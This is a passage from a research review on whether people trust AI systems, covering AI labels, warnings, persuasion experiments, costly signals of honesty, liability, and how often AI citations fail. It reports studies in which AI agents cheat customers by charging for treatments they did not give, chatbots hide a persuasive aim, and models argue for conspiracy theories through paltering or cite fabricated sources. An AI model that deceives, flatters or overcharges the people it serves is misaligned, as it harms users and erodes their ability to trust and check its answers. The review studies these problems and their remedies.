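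The reason may be that a mixture lets people compare profiles. A traveller can play safe by choosing a host who seems to have written his own, but if AI wrote every profile, authorship gives her no reason to prefer one host to another. If so, the penalty should be smaller inside a chatbot, where everything comes from AI, than in a news feed or an online shop. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes Amazon as a place where buyers can suspect any book because they cannot verify who wrote it.

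Readers don't seem to discount writing for AI involvement they can't see. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports that using AI to refine an unlabelled post carried no penalty by default. But people suspect AI where there is none. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults a real news article with either a press photograph or a closely matched AI image. Of those who saw the press photograph without a credit, 47 percent later said it was AI-generated, about the share expected from guessing.

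People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up for the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. Using an AI image or labelling it made little difference, with between 36 and 40 percent signing up in each of the four groups. This suggests that suspecting an outlet of using AI makes people less willing to sign up, whether or not the suspicion is correct. However, Adena and colleagues could not assign beliefs at random, and people who already disliked the outlet may have been more likely to suspect it of using AI.

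### A label that favoured false posts

In one Chinese experiment, an AI label made readers worse at telling true from false. In spring 2024, 433 people rated eight science posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were correct, and four repeated debunked rumours about food or health. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice that they had been detected as AI-generated.

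On a five-point scale, the notice lowered readers' credibility ratings of correct posts by about 0.2 points and raised their ratings of false posts by about 0.7. This nearly eliminated the gap between the two, since readers who saw no notice rated correct posts only about 0.8 points above false ones.

The researchers suggest that the notice made people see machines as objective, which made false claims that sounded factual more believable. Perhaps the notice just made readers less sure of their own judgment. The researchers had used a pretest to select correct posts that looked credible and false ones that looked doubtful, so greater uncertainty would have moved the ratings of both towards the middle of the scale.

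The sample was small and unusual, since about 85 percent of the participants had a university degree and half were in their twenties. They saw only four false posts, on two topics. Altay and Gilardi found no such reversal in their much larger experiments, though attitudes towards AI are more favourable in China, so the effect might differ there. The rise for false posts needs replication before anyone relies on it. The penalty for correct posts fits better with other research, and it was largest among people with the most negative attitudes towards AI, as we would expect if the silencing argument is right.

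### Labels and changes of mind

The effect of an AI label mostly disappears when researchers measure how much a message influences people. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author.

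On average, support for the policy rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that rise by about 0.1 points, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 2 points. Support rose about 1 point less with the AI label than with the human label, but this difference was not statistically significant. Inattention can't explain the small effect of the AI label, because about 95 percent of those who saw the label believed it.

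Unlike most of the news studies, Gallegos and colleagues also found no effect on how accurate people thought the message was. Calling the AI an "expert" may have helped. They also chose policies on which few people have firm views, so that the messages would have a chance to persuade. Older participants, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether labelling a chatbot as AI changes how much it persuades people. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points either way.

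The label added little information, because 98 to 99 percent of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI. So the experiment can't show how they would have responded to a human. For that comparison, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite Boissin and colleagues, who found that conversations with an AI were about equally persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human.

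Neither persuasion experiment included a group that heard no argument, so part of each shift may come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. This should not affect the comparison between labels. Both experiments also used topics chosen because people were open to persuasion on them. A label might matter more to someone looking for a reason to dismiss the message.

Gallegos and colleagues suggest that logical, fact-based writing is credible whoever wrote it. In the pooling example, the listener heard only "yes", so she had to judge the answer by its source. A reader who gets reasons can judge those too. This might explain why people in Lu and colleagues' comparison gave an AI verdict without reasons less weight than their own impressions, while arguments carried almost as much weight when people knew that AI had written them. If so, honest and dishonest systems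 alike could escape much of the discount by explaining their answers.

### Warnings that lower trust

Unlike a label, which only identifies something as coming from AI, a warning gives people a reason to distrust it, and so comes closer to the general distrust in the silencing argument. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 Americans in total. Most participants read a misleading article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. Some of them first read a passage explaining that AI systems repeat human biases and make things up.

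The warning lowered trust in AI-generated information in both experiments, but did not significantly reduce the article's effect on people's views on trickle-down economics. In the second experiment, the warning even said that AI can invent statistics and experts, and the article cited a professor who did not exist. The article was also no less influential with a ChatGPT byline than with a human one.

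Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, found something similar with flattery. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong lowered trust in it, but did not make people significantly less sure that they were in the right or more willing to make amends. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured.

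The evidence for a gap between trust and influence is limited here. In the second experiment by Spearing and colleagues, warned readers relied on the article 0.25 standard deviations less than other readers. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers called the evidence for no effect only "anecdotal". In the flattery experiment, warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09. The second effect was not significant, but the first was not much larger. Warnings may well reduce influence a little, but they clearly don't remove most of it.

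Spearing and colleagues suspect that warned readers did not know enough economics to see what was wrong with the article. A fact-check after the article did significantly reduce its influence. Combining the warning with the fact-check worked slightly better than the fact-check alone, and left the article with no detectable effect. So distrust may matter more when people have another account to believe. The woman taking the statin had another account, because a doctor had prescribed the antibiotic. An honest system that contradicts a doctor, or what someone already thinks, could lose more influence than these experiments suggest.

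### Telling people what a chatbot is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group both the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for a particular position using facts and evidence and to conceal that it was trying to persuade people. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the others. Participants also argued back more in their minds, found the conversation more manipulative and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot.

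People therefore seem to discount what a persuader says more because of its motive than because it is a machine. Learning about the instructions lowered perceived honesty, while the label alone changed neither perceived manipulation nor how warmly people felt about the chatbot. But participants learned about the aim, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The order to conceal the aim may have offended people more than the aim itself. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also didn't test a chatbot whose stated purpose was to give a balanced answer, so we don't know whether an honest system would gain anything by disclosing its purpose.

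People also couldn't tell from the disclosure whether the chatbot's arguments were true. A health ministry that openly used a chatbot to promote a safe vaccine might lose influence in the same way as a company promoting a useless supplement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise this worry about governments and other institutions that want to inform the public. They also point out that the chatbot's operator chooses what to report in such a disclosure, and that this information can be misleading.

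### Whether truth has an advantage

If people judge AI mostly by its arguments, honest systems could still do better than dishonest ones, provided true claims come with better arguments. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this with 2,724 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to argue for or against it. The researchers used conspiracy theories as a stand-in for claims with poor evidence, although some conspiracy theories are true.

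The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers instructed the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Another AI system then checked the claims in every conversation against the web and scored them for accuracy from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief after it argued for the theory | Change after it argued against | Average accuracy of claims, for / against |
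|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | +13.7 points | −12.1 points | 70 / 79 |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 77 / 89 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.8 points | −11.2 points | 90 / 91 |

In the first two experiments, arguing for the theories worked about as well on average as arguing against them. But in the first experiment, arguments against a theory moved 16 percent of people by 40 points or more, while arguments for one moved only 8 percent that far.

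Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for the theories by more than half, but did not significantly change the effect of arguing against them. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really do so. Often it began by defending the theory, then brought in accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Even when it did as instructed, arguing for a theory moved people about 3 points less than arguing against one.

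Truth therefore helped when both sides had to keep to it. When one side could invent evidence, people could not reliably tell it from real evidence. Accurate claims could also mislead them. In the third experiment, even the conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the theories by about 8 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression, as the drug company's assistant did.

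In the first experiment, trust in AI rose more after GPT-4o promoted a conspiracy theory (0.51 points on a seven-point scale) than after it argued against one (0.37 points). People also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and as containing more new information. The second experiment showed the same pattern. Participants had chosen theories they found half plausible, so GPT-4o may have pleased them by taking their suspicions seriously when it argued for the theories. But a company that used such ratings to decide which system to release would have chosen the misleading one.

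After these conversations, the researchers told everyone who had talked to the promoter that it might have misled them, then had an AI correct the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 17.7 points, to below where it had started. People who had just learned that one AI had deceived them were willing to accept corrections from another a few minutes later. The researchers' own statement must have caused some of the drop, but the second AI would have been much less effective if people strongly discounted everything AI says.

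### What remains of the silencing argument

These experiments count most strongly against the second premise, that listeners give every AI statement the weight an average system's statements deserve. People who read an argument seem to judge it largely by its content, and knowing that AI wrote it changes their judgment little. The first premise, that listeners cannot tell honest systems from dishonest ones, fits the results better, since invented evidence persuaded people about as well as real evidence did. Together these results suggest that distrust of AI does little to stop people from believing dishonest systems, a problem the silencing argument misses.

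The third premise, that honest systems have less influence than they should, is hard to judge because nobody knows how far a good argument should move people on these topics. At least among people who hear the argument, knowing that the source is AI seems to explain little of any shortfall. The fourth premise, that honesty stops being an advantage, might still be true, because in the conspiracy experiments the misleading system was as persuasive as the other one and people liked it more.

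People also risk nothing by changing their opinions about student athletes or old conspiracies. They may be much warier of AI when deciding whether to stop a medicine or claim a tax exemption, and pooling should hurt honest systems most in those decisions. Persuasion experiments on policies and conspiracy theories can't show how much weight people give AI in such decisions.

The experiments also cannot show how many people distrust AI too much to ask it anything. Participants had agreed to take part, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required theirs to complete at least two rounds of conversation. Outside an experiment, people can ignore the chatbot or leave after its first sentence. In a Quinnipiac poll, 27 percent of respondents said they had never used AI tools. If a conversation moves people by 12.6 points, but that share of the public never has one, the average shift across the public would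 be about 9.2 points.

That loss of 3.4 points is larger than any effect of the AI label in either persuasion experiment. Distrust probably explains only part of it, since some people have no use for AI. But giving better answers won't help an honest system win over the people who avoid AI out of distrust, because they never see those answers.

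## Signals that honest systems can afford and dishonest ones cannot

Distrust probably harms honest systems most among people who avoid AI altogether and people who would lose a lot by acting on a wrong answer. To win them over, an honest system's developer has to offer something that a dishonest system's developer can't or won't. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, often by asking how good workers can prove their ability to employers who have never met them.

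### Why "I am honest" tells a listener nothing

Suppose a chatbot opens every conversation with "I only say what I have good grounds to believe." Any developer can add that line for free, and the developer of a dishonest system has at least as much to gain from it. If the line won listeners' trust, every chatbot would soon have it, and it would no longer help listeners tell which systems are honest.

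Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs the same to send whether it is true or false. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, cheap talk conveys nothing when the sender wants the same response regardless of the truth. The claim "I am honest" is an example, because every developer wants users to believe its system.

Some cheap talk is informative. A woman who texts a friend that she is in the café on the corner has no reason to lie, since she wants the friend to find her. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such talk can be credible but does not generally lead to efficient outcomes.

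Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows a fact and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. They proved that when the two want similar but not identical things, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the fact lies in.

Suppose a garden centre's chatbot advises customers on how much fertiliser to buy. A customer may need anything from 0 to 100 kilograms, with every amount equally likely. The chatbot can work out the right amount from her description of the garden, but the garden centre would like her to buy 10 kilograms more than she needs. She can't trust an exact figure, because if customers believed the figures, the garden centre would have the chatbot add 10. If customers then subtracted 10, the garden centre would have a reason to add more.

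She can trust a vaguer answer. Suppose the chatbot says "a little" when she needs less than 30 kilograms and "a lot" when she needs more, and she buys the middle of the range it indicates, which is 15 or 65 kilograms. If she needs exactly 30, the garden centre would like to sell her 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so both answers suit it equally well. If she needs less than 30, it prefers to sell her 15, and if she needs more, it prefers 65. The garden centre therefore has no reason to make the chatbot lie.

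If the garden centre wanted to sell only 1 kilogram too much, the chatbot could credibly distinguish up to seven ranges. If it wanted to sell at least 25 kilograms too much, the chatbot's answers would provide no useful information.

People can sometimes take an AI system at its word, provided they know that its developer's interests are close to theirs. They often don't know this, which makes it hard for an honest system to be believed. Its developer can say that no sponsor influences the system's answers, but a dishonest developer could say the same.

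### What a signal has to cost

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes how workers can credibly signal ability that employers can't observe. If able workers find a degree easier to get than other workers do, and the extra pay is worth the effort only to them, only they will get degrees. Employers can then infer ability from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful. The key requirement, as LSE's *Signaling and Screening* (2009) summarises it, is that the signal is less burdensome for more productive workers.

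Applied to AI, a *costly signal* separates honest systems from dishonest ones when

cost to an honest source < gain from being believed < cost to a dishonest source.

A credible signal of honesty has to cost an honest developer less than a dishonest one. A $10 million advertising campaign costs both the same, so if being believed is worth more than $10 million, both will pay for it and the campaign won't show which one is honest.

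A bond can do this. Suppose a developer promises to pay 100 each time someone catches its system in a falsehood, and that people catch half of all falsehoods. An honest system gets 2 percent of its statements wrong and a dishonest one 30 percent. Being believed is worth 10 per statement to either developer. The average cost of the promise per statement is

- for the honest system, 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1
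- for the dishonest system, 0.30 × 0.5 × 100 = 15

The honest developer makes a net gain of 9 on each statement, while the dishonest one would lose 5. Only the honest developer will make the promise, so listeners can believe the systems that come with it.

| Penalty per detected falsehood | Cost per statement, honest system | Cost per statement, dishonest system | Who gains by promising |
|---|---|---|---|
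| 50 | 0.5 | 7.5 | Both |
| 100 | 1 | 15 | Honest developer only |
| 500 | 5 | 75 | Honest developer only |
| 2,000 | 20 | 300 | Neither |

Any penalty between about 67 and 1,000 separates the honest developer from the dishonest one. With a smaller penalty, the dishonest developer could also afford the promise. With a larger one, even the honest developer couldn't, because honest systems also make mistakes. If people caught only 5 percent of falsehoods, a bond could still work, but the penalty would have to be between 667 and 10,000.

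A bond like this penalizes false statements, whether or not they are dishonest. An honest system that answered difficult questions and got 25 percent wrong would cost its developer 12.5 per statement. The developer would do better to drop the bond or have the system refuse difficult questions. The drug company's assistant, which misleads only by omission, would cost its developer almost nothing.

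A dishonest developer can also choose when to lie. Suppose the penalty for a detected falsehood is 100 and half of falsehoods are detected, so each lie costs the developer 50 on average. If the system is as careful as an honest one except when a sponsor pays 500 for a false claim, the developer still gains 450 on average from that claim. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter the most profitable lie, not just the average one.

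### Marks that some dishonest systems also have

Few real signals separate honest and dishonest sources completely, but an imperfect one can still help a great deal. Suppose, as in the earlier pooling example, that 40 percent of systems are honest. All the honest systems have some mark, such as a bond or a certificate, and so do 10 percent of the dishonest ones. The chance that a marked system is honest is

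0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.87

In that example, a "yes" from a marked system justifies 89 percent confidence, compared with 68 percent for an unknown system. The importer, who needs to be more than 75 percent confident before claiming her tariff exemption, can now act on the answer.

The benefit shrinks as more dishonest developers obtain the mark. If half of them had it, a marked system would have a 57 percent chance of being honest, and a "yes" from it would justify 76 percent confidence, barely enough for the importer. If all of them had it, the mark would not help the importer distinguish honest systems from dishonest ones.

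Marks can also hurt honest systems that lack them. Suppose only half the honest systems have the mark, perhaps because small developers can't afford it. A marked system then has a 77 percent chance of being honest, while an unmarked one has a 27 percent chance, down from 40 percent before any system had the mark. People would be right to trust the unmarked honest systems less, even though those systems had not changed.

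### How generative AI cheapened careful writing

Careful writing used to be a useful signal because it took effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how this signal lost much of its value on Freelancer.com, where people apply for small programming jobs with a price and a short written proposal. Before ChatGPT, applicants spent about a minute and a half on average reading the job post and writing the proposal. Employers could still learn from that small effort, because applicants who spent longer wrote proposals that fitted the job better and, once hired, were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating.

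Galdin and Silbert had a language model score how closely each proposal fitted its job. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved the applicant's chances as much as asking for $25.67 less, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. In 2024, after AI writing tools had spread, the same difference in score was worth only $14.85. By then, a well-fitted proposal no longer predicted a five-star rating. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer to write fitted the job less well.

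The proposals' scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer tell from the differences who had made an effort.

To estimate how this could affect hiring, Galdin and Silbert simulated the market before ChatGPT with written proposals removed as a signal. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. This was partly because more able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out when applicants could compete only on price. The simulation is an extreme case, since real employers still gave proposals some weight.

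Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that employers on the same website began giving less weight to all tailored cover letters. In April 2023 the site gave paying members a tool that wrote a tailored letter in one click, and employers couldn't see who had used it. In more than 5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs, the link between a letter's tailoring and the chance that the employer replied fell by 52 percent.

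The link fell by 70 percent for letters written with the tool, so employers may have recognised some of them. It also fell by 36 percent for the other letters, so people who still wrote their own seem to have lost much of the benefit. But applicants may have written some of these other letters with GPT-4, which had come out a month earlier, without the researchers knowing.

Employers gave 22 percent more weight to applicants' reputation scores when deciding whom to contact. This is sensible, but it favours established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the months they studied.

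The employers adjusted within the first month, and those with recent hiring experience adjusted most. They had money at stake and could later see how the work turned out. Chatbot users often get no such feedback, and some still treat fluent, confident prose as a sign of credibility. Good writing can't set an honest system apart, because a dishonest one can produce it just as easily.

A signal that becomes easier to imitate can still work, but sending it may take more effort. In the theoretical model in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026), AI saves less able people more effort than it saves able ones. Able people can still prove their ability, but only with much more impressive work, and the extra effort can exceed what AI saves them. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) similarly finds that the most able workers work harder than they did before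 AI, unless AI is very cheap.

Vaccari also models evidence that is harder for AI to imitate, such as a supervised work trial, which gives capable people another way to stand out. But employers don't always learn more from more of this checking, because the companies that sell AI tools may respond by serving different customers. For an AI system, the equivalent of a work trial might be a test that its developer doesn't control. A promise to pay for errors also remains a useful signal when AI makes writing easy, because its cost depends on how often the system is wrong.

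### Making AI experts liable

A *warranty*, a developer's promise to compensate users for errors, is a signal like the bond. A law that holds every developer liable makes some kinds of dishonesty unprofitable, but it doesn't reveal who is honest because nobody can opt out.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* tested such a rule with human customers and AI experts. Each customer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, and didn't know which. A cheap treatment fixed only small problems, while an expensive one fixed both. The expert knew which problem the customer had and chose the treatment. Customers saw only the experts' prices and could either approach an expert or leave with a small guaranteed payment. The AI experts ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and were told to earn as much as possible.

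With no rules, the AI always gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. Many customers seem to have expected this, as only 44 to 50 percent approached an AI expert, compared with 66 percent for human experts. When experts were liable for fixing whatever problem the customer had, this gap disappeared, and about 78 percent of customers approached the expert, whether AI or human.

Letting customers verify which treatment they received did much less. It prevented experts from charging for a different treatment, but customers still couldn't tell whether they needed the one they got. Similarly, a chatbot that shows a user the 20 web pages it searched lets her see that it did some work, but not whether its answer is right.

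In one version of this test, the AI first saw data from a market of human experts and copied a common human pricing pattern, setting prices that gave it the same profit on either treatment. This left it no financial reason to cheat, and customers approached it as often as they approached human experts. It still gave the cheap treatment to people with big problems. Prices that are a fair sign of honesty in human experts were therefore misleading when an AI set them.

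Liability stopped only the cheating it covered. Under liability, AI experts fixed every problem but always charged for the expensive treatment. In two of the three versions of the experiment, their customers ended up with less money than customers of human experts. A law that made developers liable for false statements would probably have the same weakness, because developers could still profit from statements that were true but slanted.

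### What a promise to pay is worth

The liability rule in that experiment was perfectly enforced because the software didn't let experts leave a problem unsolved. Outside the laboratory, someone has to notice the error, prove that it caused harm, and find a company that can pay.

Many errors would go unpenalized because no one detects them. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that two drugs are safe together and she later has muscle pain, she may blame her age or the gym. The penalty could in theory be larger to make up for this, but a company can't pay more than it has. A dishonest developer might also collect its profits and close before the claims arrive. Requiring developers to deposit the money with a third party in advance would prevent this, but small honest developers might not have enough.

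*Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) combines several of these limits in a model of firms that use AI to provide expert services, such as legal advice and audits. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and assumed many of the model's numbers, so its results are best read as one practitioner's illustration.

In the model, a firm promises to pay a client if its work fails. To cover the client's loss on average, the payment has to be at least the loss divided by the chance of proving the failure. If a client stands to lose $100,000 and can prove half of all failures, the firm has to promise $200,000. But a promise is worth no more than the firm can pay, and courts may refuse to enforce a penalty much larger than the loss. Bauer assumes that US courts enforce payments only up to about the size of the loss. If so, no promise in the US can fully compensate clients unless they can prove every failure.

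Failures become harder to prove if clients check one AI's work with another. Bauer cites Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, who studied more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Suppose a client could prove 80 percent of failures with an independent check. If 60 percent of failures come from errors that many models share, and the client's AI checker misses 40 percent of those, the client could prove only 61 percent of failures. The firm would then have to promise to pay 1.64 times the loss instead of 1.25 times.

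Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg found that the errors of larger and more accurate models overlap heavily, even when different companies built them. These models may make fewer errors in total, but a second model may be less likely to catch those that remain. This problem mostly disappears when the check doesn't depend on a model's judgment, such as when an accountant compares figures with a separate ledger.

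Insurance normally lets a firm promise to pay more than it owns. But Bauer reports that since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. By spring, several large insurers had filed to use these clauses or their own versions. Specialist AI insurance is available but typically covers only about $10 million to $25 million per risk.

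Bauer considers 24 combinations of service and country to see how much this matters. With insurance, the firm's ability to pay is the tighter limit in 3 of them, and the law is the tighter limit in the other 21. If insurers exclude AI and firms can pay only 15 percent as much from their own money, ability to pay becomes the tighter limit in 11. The 15 percent is an assumption, and insurers may not add the exclusion to every policy, so the actual effect could be much smaller.

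According to Bauer, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025. But a revised Product Liability Directive makes software producers liable without proof of fault from December 2026.

Bauer's model probably understates liability's strength as a signal, because it requires that the promise compensate clients in full. The bond described earlier separated honest from dishonest developers without compensating anyone, because it only had to cost dishonest developers more than they gained.

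The legal limit on penalties could still undermine such a bond. Suppose each falsehood costs a user 40, and courts won't enforce a higher penalty. A penalty of 40 would cost the dishonest developer only 6 per statement on average. Being believed is worth 10 per statement, so the dishonest developer would make the promise too.

### Why silence should give a source away

A developer can also publish evidence about its system instead of promising money. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied what happens when sources can withhold information. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes their work as assuming that sources cannot lie. Under ideal conditions, even sources with something to hide end up revealing it, which economists call *unravelling*.

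Suppose auditors find that five AI systems have error rates of 2, 8, 15, 25 and 30 percent. Each developer can publish its result or keep it secret, but cannot fake it. If nobody published, people would assume the average of 16 percent for every system, so the developers with rates of 2, 8 and 15 percent would do better to publish. People would then assume an average of 27.5 percent for the other two systems, so the developer with 25 percent would publish as well. Only the developer with the highest error rate would keep its result secret, and people could infer that rate from its silence.

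Honest developers would then need no bond. But unravelling depends on people knowing that the evidence exists and costs little to provide. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) points out that silence becomes ambiguous when evidence is sometimes unavailable or expensive to check.

Suppose each of the five developers has only a 50 percent chance of having had an audit, and people can't tell which have. A developer who publishes nothing may then be hiding a bad result or may have no result to publish. If the developers with error rates of 25 and 30 percent hide their results, the systems without published results will have an average error rate of about 19 percent. Those two developers gain by staying silent, since people will think their systems are better than they are. Developers with good systems but no audit lose, since people will think their systems are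 worse than they are. Requiring audits, or at least a public list of who has had one, would restore the pressure to publish.

Reliable disclosure can greatly help honest systems. In another part of *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, human experts could let an AI set their prices and choose treatments, and could decide its aim. With no liability or verifiability rule, 80 percent of customers approached an expert when they could see the AI's aim, compared with 66 percent when they could not. When the aim was visible, the share of experts who chose an AI that aimed only at their own profit fell from 53 to 11 percent, and the share who chose one that aimed at the greatest total benefit to expert and customer rose from 20 to 58 percent. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that revealing a chatbot's hidden aim to persuade people halved its influence. These results suggest that revealing a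 better aim can also help a system.

However, the researchers showed customers the AI's actual instructions, so the experts had no say in the disclosure. When every AI was instructed to favor the expert's profit, disclosing this cut the share of customers who approached an expert from 70 to 56 percent and reduced experts' earnings. Developers of such systems would therefore prefer to hide the instructions or lie about them. A chatbot company can say its product serves users first whether or not that is true, so the statement isn't credible unless someone outside the company can check it.

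A source that cannot lie about checkable facts can still choose which ones to mention. Mahmud and colleagues had language models play both sides in simulated job applications, insurance claims and used-car sales. One model described a candidate, claim or car, and the other could pay to check some of the description. The describing models switched between inventing, exaggerating and omitting facts depending on how easily the other side could check them. Models that were good at persuading were often poor at resisting persuasion.

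People can partly protect themselves from omissions by deciding in advance what they need to know. A patient who asks a drug company's assistant about its pill may hear only true and flattering facts. If she asks what the alternatives are and what each costs, the assistant has to name the generic, tell a lie she can check with a pharmacist, or avoid a question that an honest system would have no reason to avoid.

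## Citations that a reader can check

Asking a drug company's AI assistant about cheaper alternatives only helps a patient if she can check the answer. Many AI systems now link to their sources, so she could start by opening those links.

### What a citation has to do

A citation gives a reader good reason to believe a statement if

- the cited page exists;
- it supports the statement;
- it is a good source on the question; and
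- the system has not left out important evidence against the statement.

A citation that fails one of these tests can look just like one that passes them all. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series, a mathematical tool for approximating functions, is a finite sum. The claim cites a real calculus textbook that covers the topic but defines the series as an infinite sum.

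Researchers use two scores to measure how well citations support an answer. *Citation recall* is the share of statements needing a citation that have citations supporting them. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

Suppose the woman with the statin asks her chatbot for sources and gets this answer:

| Statement | Citations | Support |
|---|---|---|
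| The antibiotic slows the clearance of simvastatin. | A regulator's safety notice and a hospital guideline | Both support it |
| The combination can damage muscle. | The same safety notice and a general page about cholesterol | Only the notice supports it |
| A different antibiotic, azithromycin, is less likely to cause this problem. | A journal article that does not exist | None |
| She can restart the statin after finishing the antibiotic. | No citation | None |

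The citations support two of the four statements, so recall is 50 percent. Three of the five citations support their statements, so precision is 60 percent. All four statements could still be true.

A system needs to do well on both scores. If it cited a source only for its safest statement, it could have perfect precision but very low recall. If it attached ten links to every statement, it might have high recall, but the reader would have to work out which links mattered. Even perfect scores would not show that the sources were good or the answer balanced. The drug company's assistant could score 100 percent on both by accurately citing studies of the company's own pill.

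In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the citations in answers from four early AI search engines. On average, about 75 percent of citations supported the statements they were attached to. Citations fully supported 59 percent of the statements worth verifying in Microsoft's Bing Chat and 68 percent in NeevaAI.

### How often citations fail

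AI systems sometimes cite web pages that never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten AI systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave in response to 100 research questions. If an address didn't work, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and counted it as fabricated if the archive had no copy.

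By this measure, each system fabricated between 3 and 13 percent of the addresses it gave. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's *deep research agent*, a system that runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest. Since the archive doesn't have every page, some of the addresses counted as fabricated may once have been real.

A dead link is weak evidence that a system made something up. Between 5 and 18 percent of links didn't work, including links to real pages that had gone offline. About 10 percent of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent were dead, but only 3.5 percent counted as fabricated.

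Working links in AI answers often lead to pages that don't support the claims they're cited for. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions and used an AI judge to compare each claim with the page it cited. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of pages were on the right topic. But the cited pages supported from 39 percent of claims for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked, but the pages supported only 48 percent of its claims.

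The cited pages also supported a smaller share of claims as the models did more research. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use tools such as web search. With a limit of 2 uses, the cited pages supported 79 percent of GPT-5.4's claims and 80 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, those figures fell to 17 and 58 percent. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the difference. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they combine many sources.

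These support rates may be too low. When unsure, the judge counted a claim as unsupported, and a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions. But the researchers used the same method for every search limit, so a strict judge probably doesn't explain most of the fall in support.

An unsupported claim is not necessarily invented. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced citation errors in three open-source deep research systems, in which several AI agents pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 85 percent of the errors in final reports came from the agent that assembles the report. About 31 percent of that agent's errors were statements not fully supported by the notes it had received. The rest were citation problems, such as omitting a source the agent had used.

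*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Some claims came from search results that the answers didn't cite, so a reader who opened only the cited pages would have found no support for them.

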